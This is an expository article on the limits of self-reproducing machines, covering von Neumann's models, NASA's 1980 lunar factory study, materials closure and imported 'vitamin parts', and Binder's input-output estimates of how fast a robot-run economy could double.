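# Limits on self-reproducing machines: materials, energy, wear and repair

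## What a self-reproducing machine is, and three ways it can be limited

A self-reproducing machine is a machine, or a set of machines working together, that builds working copies of itself from materials that people supply or that it gathers from its surroundings. The copies can build more copies, so the number of machines can grow exponentially. The mathematician John von Neumann first studied the idea rigorously in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Since then, engineers have studied it largely as a way to build heavy industry in places where sending people and cargo is expensive, especially the Moon. They usually plan to ship a small first set of machines, called the seed, and let it grow using local materials.

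How hard it is for a machine to reproduce itself depends on what its surroundings already contain. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study, give two extreme cases. In one, a row of industrial robots is complete except for a fuse in each, and the first working robot "reproduces" by plugging a fuse into its neighbor. In the other, a machine copies itself from a plasma that holds every isotope in equal amounts. Both count as self-reproduction, but the second machine has to create much more of the order itself. The study suggests measuring the difficulty by the length of the shortest program that does the job. That length is about a million bits for von Neumann's machine in its mathematical grid, and at most a trillion for a factory that starts from lunar soil.

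### One machine, one factory, one industry

In the literature, the term "self-reproducing machine" covers systems of very different sizes. The smallest is a single device, such as a robot that takes parts from a store and assembles another robot. The next is a factory whose diggers, furnaces, machine tools and assembly robots can together copy every machine in the factory, though none can copy itself alone. The largest is a whole industry, including its mines, power stations and, so far, many people.

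Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a conference paper on the lunar factory, point out that the industrial economy already reproduces its own equipment, since the machines that make all other machines are a subset of all machines. But people still do part of the work, and the economy is enormous. The smallest set of machines that could reproduce itself unaided was unknown when Freitas and Zachary wrote. The case for a 100-ton factory therefore rests on engineering estimates for that factory, which include an allowance for a few percent of parts from Earth.

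A factory can also grow without copying itself. The NASA team distinguished replication, in which a machine makes a complete second machine, from growth, in which it adds to its own mass. Some designs combine the two. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, describes a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it begins to replicate. The difference matters little when calculating growth, since one can count tonnes of machinery instead of machines.

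### From von Neumann's models to the lunar factory

Von Neumann started from an apparent difference between machines and living things, which was that machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves. An assembly line makes cars, for example, but cars can't make an assembly line. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describe him as searching for a threshold of complexity beyond which machines could make others as complex as themselves. Self-reproduction also seemed to involve an infinite regress. A machine that copies itself needs a description of itself, and because the description is part of the machine, it must contain a description of the description, and so on.

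He solved this problem by using the description twice, so that nothing has to contain itself. The machine first follows the description as instructions and builds a new body with an empty memory. It then copies the description into that memory without acting on it, and switches the new machine on.

Von Neumann worked this out in two models. In the kinematic model, a machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, tests whether it is the one the tape specifies, throws it back if not, and joins the right ones together. He presented this model in lectures in 1948 and 1949, and it appeared in print in 1951, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). The model was hard to treat with mathematical rigor, so his colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid of cells instead. In the resulting cellular model, each cell is in one of 29 states and changes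 according to its own state and those of its four neighbors. Von Neumann designed a machine in this grid that extends an arm into empty cells and turns them into a copy of itself. He worked on the manuscript in 1952 and 1953 but never finished it. Arthur Burks published it in 1966 (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

The models showed that self-reproduction involves no contradiction. They have little bearing on how fast real machines could reproduce or how long they would last, because the parts in the models are always available and do not wear out. Freitas and Gilbreath note that the cellular machine is highly susceptible to signal errors, and that it cannot find out the state of an unfamiliar cell, which severely restricts repair. Von Neumann also planned a probabilistic model, perhaps to get reliable behavior from unreliable elements, but no finished work on it is known.

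According to Freitas and Merkle, the mathematician Edward Moore made the first known proposal to put self-reproducing machines to practical use. In a magazine article, *Artificial Living Plants*, Moore (1956) described a machine that would sit on the seashore, take its raw materials from air, water and sand, run on sunlight, and build more of its kind. People would harvest the machines for a material such as magnesium. He proposed that designers judge every choice of process or material by its effect on the time a population takes to double. Doubling in six months or a year would make the plants very successful, while doubling only as fast as money at compound interest would make them a poor investment. He also considered losses from internal failure and natural disasters, and warned that the plants would soon fill the oceans and continents if people let them multiply without limit. The article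 therefore covers speed, size and survival, though Moore did not treat them as separate subjects.

NASA's 1980 summer study, held over ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara, produced the design that later writers discuss most often. Its growing factory starts as a 100-ton seed, which unfolds into a disk 120 meters across under a canopy of solar cells. Robots strip-mine the soil around the disk, chemical plants separate it into elements, and other machines cast, cut and assemble parts. By the team's estimates, the seed makes 100 tons of its own components in a working year. The team chose the one-year copying time as a trial value, then checked that rough estimates of mass and power were consistent with it. The study therefore shows that a one-year doubling was not obviously unrealistic, but it doesn't calculate how fast such a factory would run.

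### The arithmetic of growth

Let each machine build b copies a year, and let a fraction d of the machines wear out each year. A stock of N machines then gains bN and loses dN per year, and its growth rate is

g = b − d.

Freitas and Merkle give the same relation in the notation of population biology, as births minus deaths. If b and d stay constant, a stock of N₀ machines becomes N₀e^(gt) after t years, where g = b − d. When b is larger than d, the stock doubles every 0.69/g years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). When they are equal, the stock stays level, and when d is larger, it shrinks even if the remaining machines keep building.

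A 100-ton seed that doubles every year without losses grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten years, to 102,400 tons. In the equation, b and g are both 0.69 because d is zero. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year while the rest go on building at the same rate, the growth rate g falls to 0.59 and the doubling time rises to 14 months. After ten years the stock is about 37,700 tons, little more than a third of what it would have been without wear.

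The NASA study has the same ten doublings in its table of growth: 1,024 units with an output of 102,400 tons a year. They take longer there. The table allows a working year for setting up the seed, and it counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night. The 1,024 units arrive in calendar year 22. (A formula in the text gives the output as 100 times the logarithm of the number of units. The table multiplies 100 by the number itself, which is what the reasoning requires.)

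A machine that copies itself once a year has a b of 0.69 rather than 1 because a half-built copy does no work. If each machine builds its own copy alone, and the copy starts work only when it is complete, the stock doubles in a year. If all the machines work together on the next copy, and each copy joins in as soon as it is ready, new capacity comes into use earlier. Freitas and Gilbreath call this "fast exponential" growth. Once the stock is large, it grows 2.72-fold each year instead of doubling, which is what the equation gives for b = 1. The doubling time drops from twelve months to a little over eight, although no machine works any faster. Two estimates that both assume "one copy a year" can therefore differ widely after a decade.

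### What compounding requires

The equation yields an exponential only while b and d hold still. Freitas and Merkle set out the conditions under which they can:

- The machines have abundant inputs of material, energy and information.
- They can dispose of their outputs, waste heat included, without hindering further copying.
- Nothing in the geometry of the site restricts where machines stand or how they move.
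- Machines do not die or break down too soon. The average machine must live longer than it takes to make a copy, and no predator or outside restriction may hold the population back.

If any of these fails, growth may slow to a polynomial (the square or the cube of the time, for instance) or stop altogether.

Room is the least obvious condition, because machines can run out of space on a surface that looks empty. Suppose identical hexagonal factories each build their copies against their own sides. After a few generations, neighbors enclose the inner units, and only units at the edge can still reproduce. The edge lengthens with the square root of the area behind it, so the population from then on grows roughly as the square of the time. Taneja and Walsh made this argument in the 1980 study. Freitas and Gilbreath accept the geometry but doubt that it would limit a real factory, which could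 keep corridors open for materials or rearrange its interior. Moore had a simpler solution, which was to give his plants wheels or a propeller so that each could move out of the way of the next. The packing argument is best read as a constraint on layout, which designers can postpone while there is free land within reach.

Growth eventually stops. This is usually modelled with the logistic equation, in which the growth rate of a stock of N machines is g(1 − N/K), where K is the largest stock the environment can carry. The curve is indistinguishable from an exponential while N is small and flattens as N approaches K. Early growth therefore gives almost no information about the size of K.

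### Limits on speed, on size and on persistence

Writers on these machines often fail to separate the questions of how fast the machines copy, where growth ends, and whether the system survives the failure of its parts. The NASA study observes that a lunar factory must eventually exhaust its local minerals and fall into disrepair, and it offers replication as the answer to both problems. Replication solves the mineral problem because a copy can go to a fresh site. It solves the disrepair problem only as long as the machines produce new copies faster than old ones fail, and a copy made of the same parts will wear out on the same schedule as its parent.

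Slow reproduction can limit self-reproducing machines even when nothing else does. A population that grows 5 percent a year takes 14 years to double. At that rate, an investor would find Moore's plants worthless even if they had an empty ocean to spread through and never broke.

The size a population can reach is a separate limit. According to the NASA table, about 3 billion seed units would cover the Moon's surface. A single seed that doubled yearly would fill it in its thirty-second year, and half the ground would still be free one year earlier. Machines that doubled twice as fast would reach the same limit in 16 years. A second Moon would give machines that double yearly one more year of growth. Better repair would not raise the limit, although it would spare the full population the work of replacing its losses.

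Persistence is easiest to see in a system that has stopped growing on purpose. In one plan in the NASA study, each factory builds three copies and then turns to useful production, which leaves a field of 40 factories after three generations (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). The factories copied fast enough and have land to spare, but the copying rate b is now zero, so the field shrinks if the failure rate d is above zero. If 5 percent of the factories failed for good each year and no one replaced them, about three would be running after fifty years and most likely none after a century. The field now needs repair, which the NASA study defines as work that a machine does on itself without adding to the number, the designed mass or the complexity of machines. With perfect repair, the 40 factories could run indefinitely without building any more.

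Rapid growth also tends to hide this last problem. In a population that doubles every year, half the machines are less than a year old, and only about one in a thousand has been running for ten years. Faults that take decades to appear will hardly show in the totals while growth lasts. They begin to matter when the population reaches its ceiling and the average age of the machines starts to rise.

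## The parts a machine cannot make for itself

A factory might cast all its own frames and housings but be unable to make ball bearings. Its copies would then stay unfinished until someone delivered the bearings, so its growth would depend on the deliveries. Closure is the engineering term for the share of its needs that a system supplies itself. Freitas and Gilbreath apply it to matter, energy and information. A system has matter closure if it can make and assemble all its parts from the materials around it. It has energy closure if it can generate enough usable power for that work, and information closure if it can direct the work without outside control. A system with closure can still take in soil and sunlight, as long as it gathers them itself.

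A system can have one kind of closure without the others. A lunar factory that operators on Earth steer by radio might make all its own parts and still lack information closure. Freitas and Merkle take the existing industrial economy as proof that closure of matter and energy is possible. For information closure, they cite computer viruses, which copy themselves without human direction. This is a weak example because a virus copies a file on a computer that someone else built and powers, which is far easier than running a mine, a smelter and a machine shop.

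### Counting closure by mass, by kind and by difficulty

Most authors state closure as a percentage of mass, because freight costs depend on weight. The NASA study also uses the Tukey ratio, which is the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of everything a copy needs. A factory with 96% closure has a Tukey ratio of 4%.

A factory can have a high percentage of closure, counted by kinds of part, and still be unable to copy itself. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study, assumes that a typical part weighs 100 grams, so a 100-ton factory has about a million parts. It also assumes about a thousand parts of each kind, and so about a thousand kinds. If the factory could make 999 of those kinds, its closure would be 99.9%, but it could not finish even one copy unless the missing kind was delivered.

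Neither count says how hard the missing part is to make. To close a gap, designers must add a machine that makes the part, and that machine has parts of its own, some of which the factory may also be unable to make. Suppose that each part on the list calls, on average, for r new parts in the machinery that produces it. A list of P parts then grows to

P(1 + r + r² + …) = P/(1 − r)

if r is below 1, and grows without end otherwise. At r = 0.5 the list doubles in length, and at r = 0.9 it becomes ten times as long. Freitas and Gilbreath point out the threshold at r = 1 but do not estimate r for any real factory.

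Georg von Tiesenhausen, a member of the NASA team, and Wesley Darbro argued that the list of machines needed to make every part must end somewhere. All existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, and one process can make several kinds, so a finite set of machines can make them all. This is correct, but it puts no useful limit on the size of the set, which might be as large as the industry of a continent.

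### What the lunar factory would make

The NASA team's 100-ton seed has eight subsystems. The masses below are the study's own estimates.

| Subsystem | Task | Mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Radio stations by which mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, return the slag | 4.4 |
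| Chemical processing | Separates soil into elements and process chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | Casts parts and finishes them by laser | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly | Stores, joins, moves and repairs machinery | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Schedules and controls the work | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63.1–145.6 |

The total leaves out the plant that makes electronics. The NASA table lists that plant in brackets at 3 tons, and the rows add up to the printed total only without it. The appendix puts the plant's mass at 7 tons and its power use at perhaps 20 kilowatts. Either mass is small compared with an uncertainty of 80 tons, so the omission hardly changes the size of the seed. But it does mean that the plant matter closure depends on most is also among the least worked out.

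A much smaller seed would need a different design. For example, the process that separates the soil with hydrofluoric acid does not scale down well below about one ton of equipment, and the seed already uses two 1.25-ton units.

The study's most careful work on closure concerns chemical elements. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. For an element n the answer is

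Rₙ = Oₙ / (EₙIₙ),

where Oₙ is the element's share of the finished factory, Iₙ its share of the soil, and Eₙ the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which they set at 0.93 throughout. If the plant extracts all the elements from the same soil one after another, the element with the highest R sets the total. For a factory built from 18 elements, complete materials closure takes 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A yearly copy therefore needs 4,500 tons of soil.

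Freitas and Zachary repeated the calculation for two other recipes. The first, "demandite", is an imaginary substance that contains 28 elements in the proportions in which Americans consumed non-fuel minerals in 1968. Making a kilogram of it takes 1,631 kilograms of soil. The second, a mix of 84 elements based on American industry in the 1970s, takes 2,984. With all three recipes, though, a factory gets past 90% closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Almost all of the digging is for the last few percent, and Freitas and Zachary conclude that it may be cheaper to import those materials.

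This calculation shows only that the soil contains the elements of a factory with the assumed composition, not that the factory can shape them into bearings or circuits. Proving that would require a complete parts list, which would take tens of thousands of working hours even for a simple system, according to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*. The appendix offers a plausibility argument instead. Complicated machines consist mostly of familiar parts such as bolts, shafts, springs, pipes and wire, and the team judged that plaster casting, vapor deposition, extrusion and laser machining can make most of them.

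The factory must also make the parts fast enough. A casting robot with a one-square-meter bay could prepare molds for about 100 typical parts at a time. To supply a million parts a year, it would have to run 10,000 cycles of 52 minutes each, which leaves about half a minute to shape each mold. That seems feasible for simple parts, especially because the robot would have patterns for most of them. The appendix does not cover microchips, which it treats as a separate branch of manufacturing.

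Freitas and Gilbreath list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments among the few percent of parts that would come from Earth. Engineers call such items "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which humans must eat because they cannot make it. The accompanying closure figure of 90 to 96% comes from earlier studies of space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. The NASA team did not work out an equivalent figure for the lunar factory's parts, so the 96% in the next calculation is an assumption and may be too high.

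### The arithmetic of imports

Suppose a factory of mass M makes a fraction C of each copy, by mass. Each copy then needs M(1 − C) from outside. Ten doublings of one factory add 1,023 copies, so the total imports for a 100-ton factory are as follows.

| Closure by mass | Imports per copy (tons) | Imports for ten doublings (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 30,690 |
| 90% | 10 | 10,230 |
| 96% | 4 | 4,092 |
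| 99% | 1 | 1,023 |

Shipping all 1,023 factories complete would take 102,300 tons. With 96% closure, the supplier ships only the vitamin parts, which weigh 4,092 tons, or 25 times less. But each doubling of the number of factories still requires twice the tonnage of the one before. If the factories double every year, the supplier who sent a 100-ton seed has to deliver about 2,050 tons of vitamin parts in the tenth year, half of the total.

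A supplier that delivers a fixed tonnage each year cannot keep up, and growth becomes linear. Suppose 40 tons arrive each year, with no stockpile. At 96% closure, this is enough for ten copies a year. A single factory that can double yearly reaches 16 units after four years. From then on the field gains ten units a year and has 76 after ten years, where full closure would have given 1,024. At 70% closure, the same tonnage is enough for one copy every nine months, and the field has about 14 units after ten years. In both cases the machines can still copy themselves as fast as before, but most are idle for lack of parts.

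Wear limits how far this linear growth can go. If 5 percent of the factories fail for good each year, a field of 200 loses ten a year, and replacing them uses the whole import budget. Salvaging chips and bearings from failed factories would raise the limit, as would exports that paid for more freight. Exponential growth can continue only if imports also grow exponentially or the import share falls toward zero.

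### Designs that plan for imports

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a small spacecraft for only partial closure. It would visit asteroids, collect metal powder and an organic binder, print parts from the mixture, and bake them into solid metal. They chose this method because the printer weighs about 5 kilograms and draws 50 watts. A printer that fuses metal powder with a laser makes stronger parts but weighs over 100 kilograms, uses a kilowatt, and is hard to copy.

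The probe makes its own frames, brackets, antennas and mechanical parts. It brings computers, sensors, radios, solar cells, lasers, optics and wiring from Earth. It makes 47 of its 70 kilograms itself, which Borgue and Hein round to 70%.

That percentage makes the design look better than it is, because most of the 47 kilograms is mining and printing equipment. A conventional probe that does the same exploring doesn't need that equipment and weighs 25 kilograms. Each copy made in space still needs 23 kilograms from Earth, so it saves about 2 kilograms of launch mass. At that rate, it takes 22 or 23 copies to offset the extra 45 kilograms in the first probe. Borgue and Hein compare launch costs and find that the design breaks even after about 17 copies, or after 7 if closure rises to 75% and 4 if it rises to 90%. They leave out development costs, which would probably be higher for the self-copying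 probe.

The supply of imported parts, chosen before launch, also limits how many probes can be built. Parts for 17 copies weigh 391 kilograms, more than five times as much as the first probe. The probes can multiply exponentially only until these parts run out.

Closure can increase as an industry grows. Borgue and Hein credit Metzger and colleagues with a staged approach, in which an industry starts with partial self-replication and gradually reaches full self-replication as its infrastructure builds up. Human workers are in a sense another heavy import, and *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) explains why planners came to look for ways to do without them. Gerard O'Neill estimated in the 1980s that a space colony would need more than 10,000 people in manufacturing before it became profitable. Robert Zubrin argued in the 1990s that such colonies were impractical because growing food took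 too much energy and, on the Moon, hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon were scarce.

The staged approach requires less imported material. Suppose the 100-ton factory has 70% closure for its first three doublings, 90% for the next three and 99% for the last four. It imports 210 tons, then 560, then 960, for a total of 1,730. That is less than half of what it would need at a constant 96%, even though it starts out much cruder. Closure matters little while the industry is small, but a plan saves much less if the difficult parts are still imported when the tonnages are large.

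Another approach is to shorten the list of materials. *Lunar Demandite* uses a typical robotic spacecraft as a model of what a lunar industry must be able to build, on the grounds that all space systems are variations on a spacecraft. Its list also has to cover the machines that do the building, from mining machines and chemical processors to assembly machines, which is harder. An independent factory cannot use an alloy of common lunar elements if refining it takes a reagent that only Earth can supply, or if the furnace needs a lining that is not on the list. Every step from the soil to the finished part has to be possible without imports. A designer may well prefer a heavier motor or a weaker alloy that meets this condition.

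### Why microchips come last

Microchips are at the top of most lists of vitamin parts. The usual reason, given by Freitas and Merkle, is that making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment. By their figures, one chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as a chip. At a chip a minute, the machine would make its own weight in chips in 24 days, which is fast enough. The difficulty is that a seed needs only a small quantity of chips, but to make them it would have to carry or build a heavy plant that would be idle most of the time.

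This objection weakens as the industry grows, because many factories can share one electronics plant. By the appendix's estimate, a 7-ton plant adds 7 percent to the mass of a single lunar factory, but only 0.07 percent when shared among a hundred. It therefore makes sense to import chips early, when the quantities are small, and build the plant later. However, the 7-ton figure is an informal estimate from 1980, and chip-making requires more than the plant itself.

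A chip plant starts with wafers, thin slices of a single silicon crystal, so another plant must first refine silicon to extreme purity and grow the crystals. To print a circuit, the chip plant coats a wafer with a light-sensitive resin, projects a pattern onto it through a mask, and etches the exposed areas with reactive chemicals. It repeats these steps many times. Specialized chemical works make the resin and the etchants. The resin is a carbon compound, and carbon is scarce on the Moon. The projector needs precise lenses, a carefully controlled light source, and a table that can line up each layer with the one below it. The firms that make the lenses need their own grinding, coating and measuring machines, and nearly all the equipment in this whole chain contains chips.

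In terms of the parts list, r probably stays above 1 for several steps along this chain before it falls. The need for chips to make chips, at the end of the chain, is less serious than it looks, because a seed can bring its first chips with it, provided the plant later makes more than it uses. The length of the chain matters more, because a missing reagent can stop production just as a missing projector can.

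Older, coarser chips would shorten the chain, since their larger features can be made with less exact optics and in dirtier conditions. They would be good enough for much factory work. Freitas and Zachary describe a machining system at the Ingersoll-Rand company in which an IBM 360/30, a computer from a 1960s product line, ran six machine tools. The computer could direct work on 16 kinds of part at once, out of about 500 that the system could make. The electronics of the time could thus control the tools, but each shift still needed three operators and a supervisor to deal with whatever went wrong.

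Memory is harder to supply. The NASA study allots the seed 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. The best memory chips of around 1980 held about 64,000 bits, so the seed would need over four million of them. At a gram each, they would weigh four tons, as much as the whole import allowance at 96% closure. A designer could reduce this a good deal, for instance by storing the site map, which takes up more than a third of the memory, on magnetic tape. Coarse chips also need more power and more connections to do the same work, and every connection can fail.

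The choice of chips depends largely on how autonomous the machines must be. In 2020, Borgue and Hein judged that AI could not yet run a large self-replicating operation, and they left some functions, including part of the navigation, to people on Earth. AI is now far more capable, but the most capable systems run on dense modern chips, which are the hardest to make. A factory controlled from Earth could use simpler chips, so it could gain matter closure by giving up information closure. To have both, it would need either a modern chip industry or software that runs well on much cruder hardware, and no design discussed here includes either.

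### When robots build robots

The phrase "robots building robots" can describe anything from an assembly line to a self-reproducing factory. The NASA team's development plan offers a useful scale:

- In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, loads its program into the copy and switches it on. The copy must then do the same, to show that it has inherited the ability.
- In phase B, the robot also assembles other products.
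- In phase C, it receives only stock such as metal bars and sheets, and must make the parts as well as the machines that make the parts.
- In phase D, it starts from soil and ore.

The team expected phase C to be much harder than phases A and B, and phase D to be the hardest. A factory that buys its motors, bearings, batteries and chips is still in phase A or B, no matter how few people work there.

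In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots controlled by minicomputers would make other robots. According to Freitas and Zachary, the company planned to employ 100 supervisors and expected output worth about $70 million in the first year. Within five years it hoped to reach $300 million with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce for that output, and it might use some of its own robots to expand. A Japanese government study of the 1970s had proposed a more ambitious factory, which ten people would run in place of about 750, and listed self-reproduction among its goals.

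Both plans used the number of workers to measure progress. That is sensible for a company that pays wages, but it is a poor measure of closure. Freitas and Zachary do not report which parts the FANUC plant would buy, so its matter closure is unknown. Its robots alone would not make up a copy of the plant, which also needed buildings, machine tools and a power supply.

A plant can also make nearly everything that goes into its product and still be unable to reproduce. Freitas and Merkle cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which the company began building in 1918. Ford's own mines, forests and plantations supplied iron ore, coal, timber and rubber, and the complex made its own steel, glass, tires and engines. By their account, it achieved almost complete closure in the manufacture of cars. But it produced cars, tractors and naval vessels, which could not build another such complex.

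Judging a robot factory by the same standard would mean listing everything in it, including the robots, presses, ovens, test benches and computers, and finding out where each item came from. An assembly line that buys every component has a matter closure of zero by mass, even if robots do all of the assembly. If it began to cast its own frames and housings, the figure might rise quickly to a half or more, because those parts are heavy. The line would still buy its chips, bearings and sensors from other companies, and it could build new robots only as fast as those companies supplied them.

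## How fast a whole industry could copy itself

A robot factory's suppliers have suppliers of their own, but the industrial economy as a whole already makes its own machines. It can make everything it needs except people, so a country that doubled its factories in a year would have nobody to staff the new ones. If it could also manufacture robots to do the work, and the computers that control them, the new factories could run at once. Growth would then depend on how quickly the existing machines could make more machines.

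### Steel and machines

Economists can use input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, to estimate how fast a whole industry could copy itself. A table lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its product. The entries for aluminum smelting include electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. Damon Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize.

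Von Neumann, who also designed self-copying automata, worked out how fast an economy of this kind can grow. A hypothetical economy with two products shows how the calculation works.

Suppose that one kind of machine does all the work. In a steel mill, a machine makes 40 tons of steel a year. In a workshop, it builds one new machine a year, using 10 tons of steel. Building one machine a year therefore takes one machine in the workshop and a quarter of a machine in the mill, or 1.25 in all. Each machine accounts for 1/1.25 = 0.8 copies a year, so b is 0.8. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, d is 0.1 and the growth rate g is 0.7, and the stock doubles in about a year.

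The economy reaches this rate only with the right mix of 20 machines in the mill for every 80 in the workshop. Suppose it starts with 5 in the mill and 95 in the workshop, and machines cannot be moved between the two. The mill makes 200 tons of steel a year, enough for 20 new machines. Ten old ones wear out, so the stock at first grows by only 10 percent a year, and most of the workshop stands idle. If the owners send the new machines to the mill, growth speeds up until the mix is right. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate that all the industries can sustain together when they reinvest everything they make.

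The example also shows why lower productivity in a small industry may do little harm to the whole economy. If each machine in the mill made only 20 tons a year, half as much as before, a copy would take 1.5 machine-years instead of 1.25, and the economy's growth rate, g, would fall by about a fifth, from 0.7 to 0.57.

With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

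Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, like the steel in the example. Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment the industries need to grow at rate g. Solving the equation gives the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

### An American economy without workers

Binder, who works at the grantmaking organization Coefficient Giving, made this calculation for the United States in a series of posts. In the first, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he used 2017 government tables covering 398 sectors, along with official figures for each sector's equipment, wear and operating hours. He assumed that robots and AI can do every job, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

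The result depends heavily on how many hours the machines run. Binder compared current operation with three busier schedules. "Full production" means plants run at capacity during their existing shifts. "Emergency" means they run day and night, as in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance and tool changes. The last schedule has no stops. The table gives the annual growth rate, with the doubling time in years in brackets.

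| Schedule | Labor is free | Robots and computers at expected cost | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.33 (2.1) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90) | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.42 (1.7) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.79 (0.88) | 0.46 (1.5) |
| No stops | 1.38 (0.50) | 1.26 (0.55) | 0.69 (1.0) |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. A coarser calculation for other rich countries gave him similar rates.

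For the middle column, he assumed a robot body that costs $30,000. At a wage of $30 an hour, a robot that works nearly all the time does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. But robots could not double every six weeks, because a robot's price covers only a small share of the cost of existing factories, mines and power stations, and a growing economy would have to build new ones.

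To calculate the cost of thinking, Binder used Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could match a human brain. On that estimate, one server with eight AI chips replaces over a hundred workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data center.

According to the table in Binder's later article, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would cut the growth rate on the emergency schedule by about two-fifths and lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but the slowdown is significant, contrary to what Binder writes in the article. A factor of ten also does not cover all of the uncertainty, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000.

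Binder also doubled the capital assumed for mining to allow for poorer ores and the cost of replacing fossil fuels. This lowered the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.70.

### Waiting for buildings

When an economy grows 3 percent a year, a two-year wait for a factory costs little, but when the economy doubles every year, materials tied up for two years could have been part of a fourfold expansion. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple model of this effect. If each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, and new capital starts work after a delay of τ years, the growth rate satisfies

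g = a·e^(−gτ).

With a = 0.8 and no delay, the growth rate g is 0.8. A half-year delay reduces it to 0.59. If machines then became ten times as productive (a = 8), growth would rise only to 2.4, because most of the capital would not yet be in use. Finishing buildings sooner helps more in an economy that can grow faster.

In the full calculation, Binder found that a two-year delay for structures alone cuts the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.49. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish in three to six months. The average wait is about half the construction time, since builders install some materials near the end. For his main estimate, he used average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment, which give growth rates of 0.59 on the emergency schedule and 0.95 with no stops,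 or doubling times of about 14 and 9 months.

These rates leave nothing for people to consume. In the steel example, each 100 machines build 80 more in a year. If the owners use half of those 80 for something other than production, the other 40 still have to replace the ten that wear out, so growth falls by more than half, from 0.7 to 0.3. With a standard economic model of how much a society would choose to save, Binder's economy doubles in 2.2 years on the emergency schedule and in 1.2 years without stops. In a simpler case from Binder, the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. The United States now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

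### Getting there from the present economy

The yearly doubling is an upper limit for an economy that has already reorganized itself around growth. The American economy has far too few machine builders to grow that fast. In Binder's calculation, construction and machinery would supply about 37 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with 6 percent now, and metals' share would rise elevenfold.

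The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long this reorganization would take. Binder grouped the economy into 71 sectors and used a computer to find the fastest path from today's mix that kept consumption at its present level. He measured progress by the output of utilities, chiefly electricity, because everything else needs energy. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since the present economy makes little of either. Utilities grow more slowly because they are already large and need a lot of equipment per unit of output.

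On current schedules, utility output doubles after 4.3 years, quadruples after 6.2, and reaches eight times its present level after 7.7. On the emergency schedule, these times shorten to 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years. If construction then takes half a year and the economy saves half its income, the first doubling again takes 4.3 years, and the second takes another 2.3. Scrapping houses and shops for their materials would save a few months at most. People still use most of these buildings, and a house contains little that would help build a factory.

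The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect. In a simpler model, investors put 13 percent of national income into a separate robot economy, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, doubling takes about twelve years. The robot economy then starts at 1/130 the size, but it makes up that difference in seven doublings.

The computer model assumes a planner who knows every industry's needs and makes no bad investments, so real investors would probably take longer. Binder also measures time only from the point when machines can do all the work. If automation arrives gradually, some of the reorganization may already have happened by then, and the rest would take less time.

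### Older methods and cheaper buildings

The methods of 2017 suit an economy in which workers are expensive and equipment lasts for decades. Binder's third part asks how much faster a robot economy could grow if it chose its methods for growth, without inventing anything new. Such an economy would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments, and removing them raises the growth rate to 0.88 a year, including construction delays. Binder is most confident about this change because it is fairly clear which things exist only for people.

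Binder's other changes depend on rougher estimates. The average plant might become as productive as the best-run plants, and industries might use more robot labor with less specialized equipment. They might also build cheaper things that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, the capital stock grows about a billionfold over a building's 30-year life, so the building's last decades are worth almost nothing. Together, these changes bring the rate to 1.28, or to 1.41 if designers cut each kind of equipment to its engineering limit. The AI model Claude supplied those limits, and Binder says no empirical figures support them.

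Binder also calculated that the maximum growth rate of the American economy, if labor were free, has more than halved since 1947 because industry has replaced workers with equipment. A steel mill of 1947 might have employed fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it needed less machinery for each ton of steel. Once labor is cheap, the old mill becomes the better investment.

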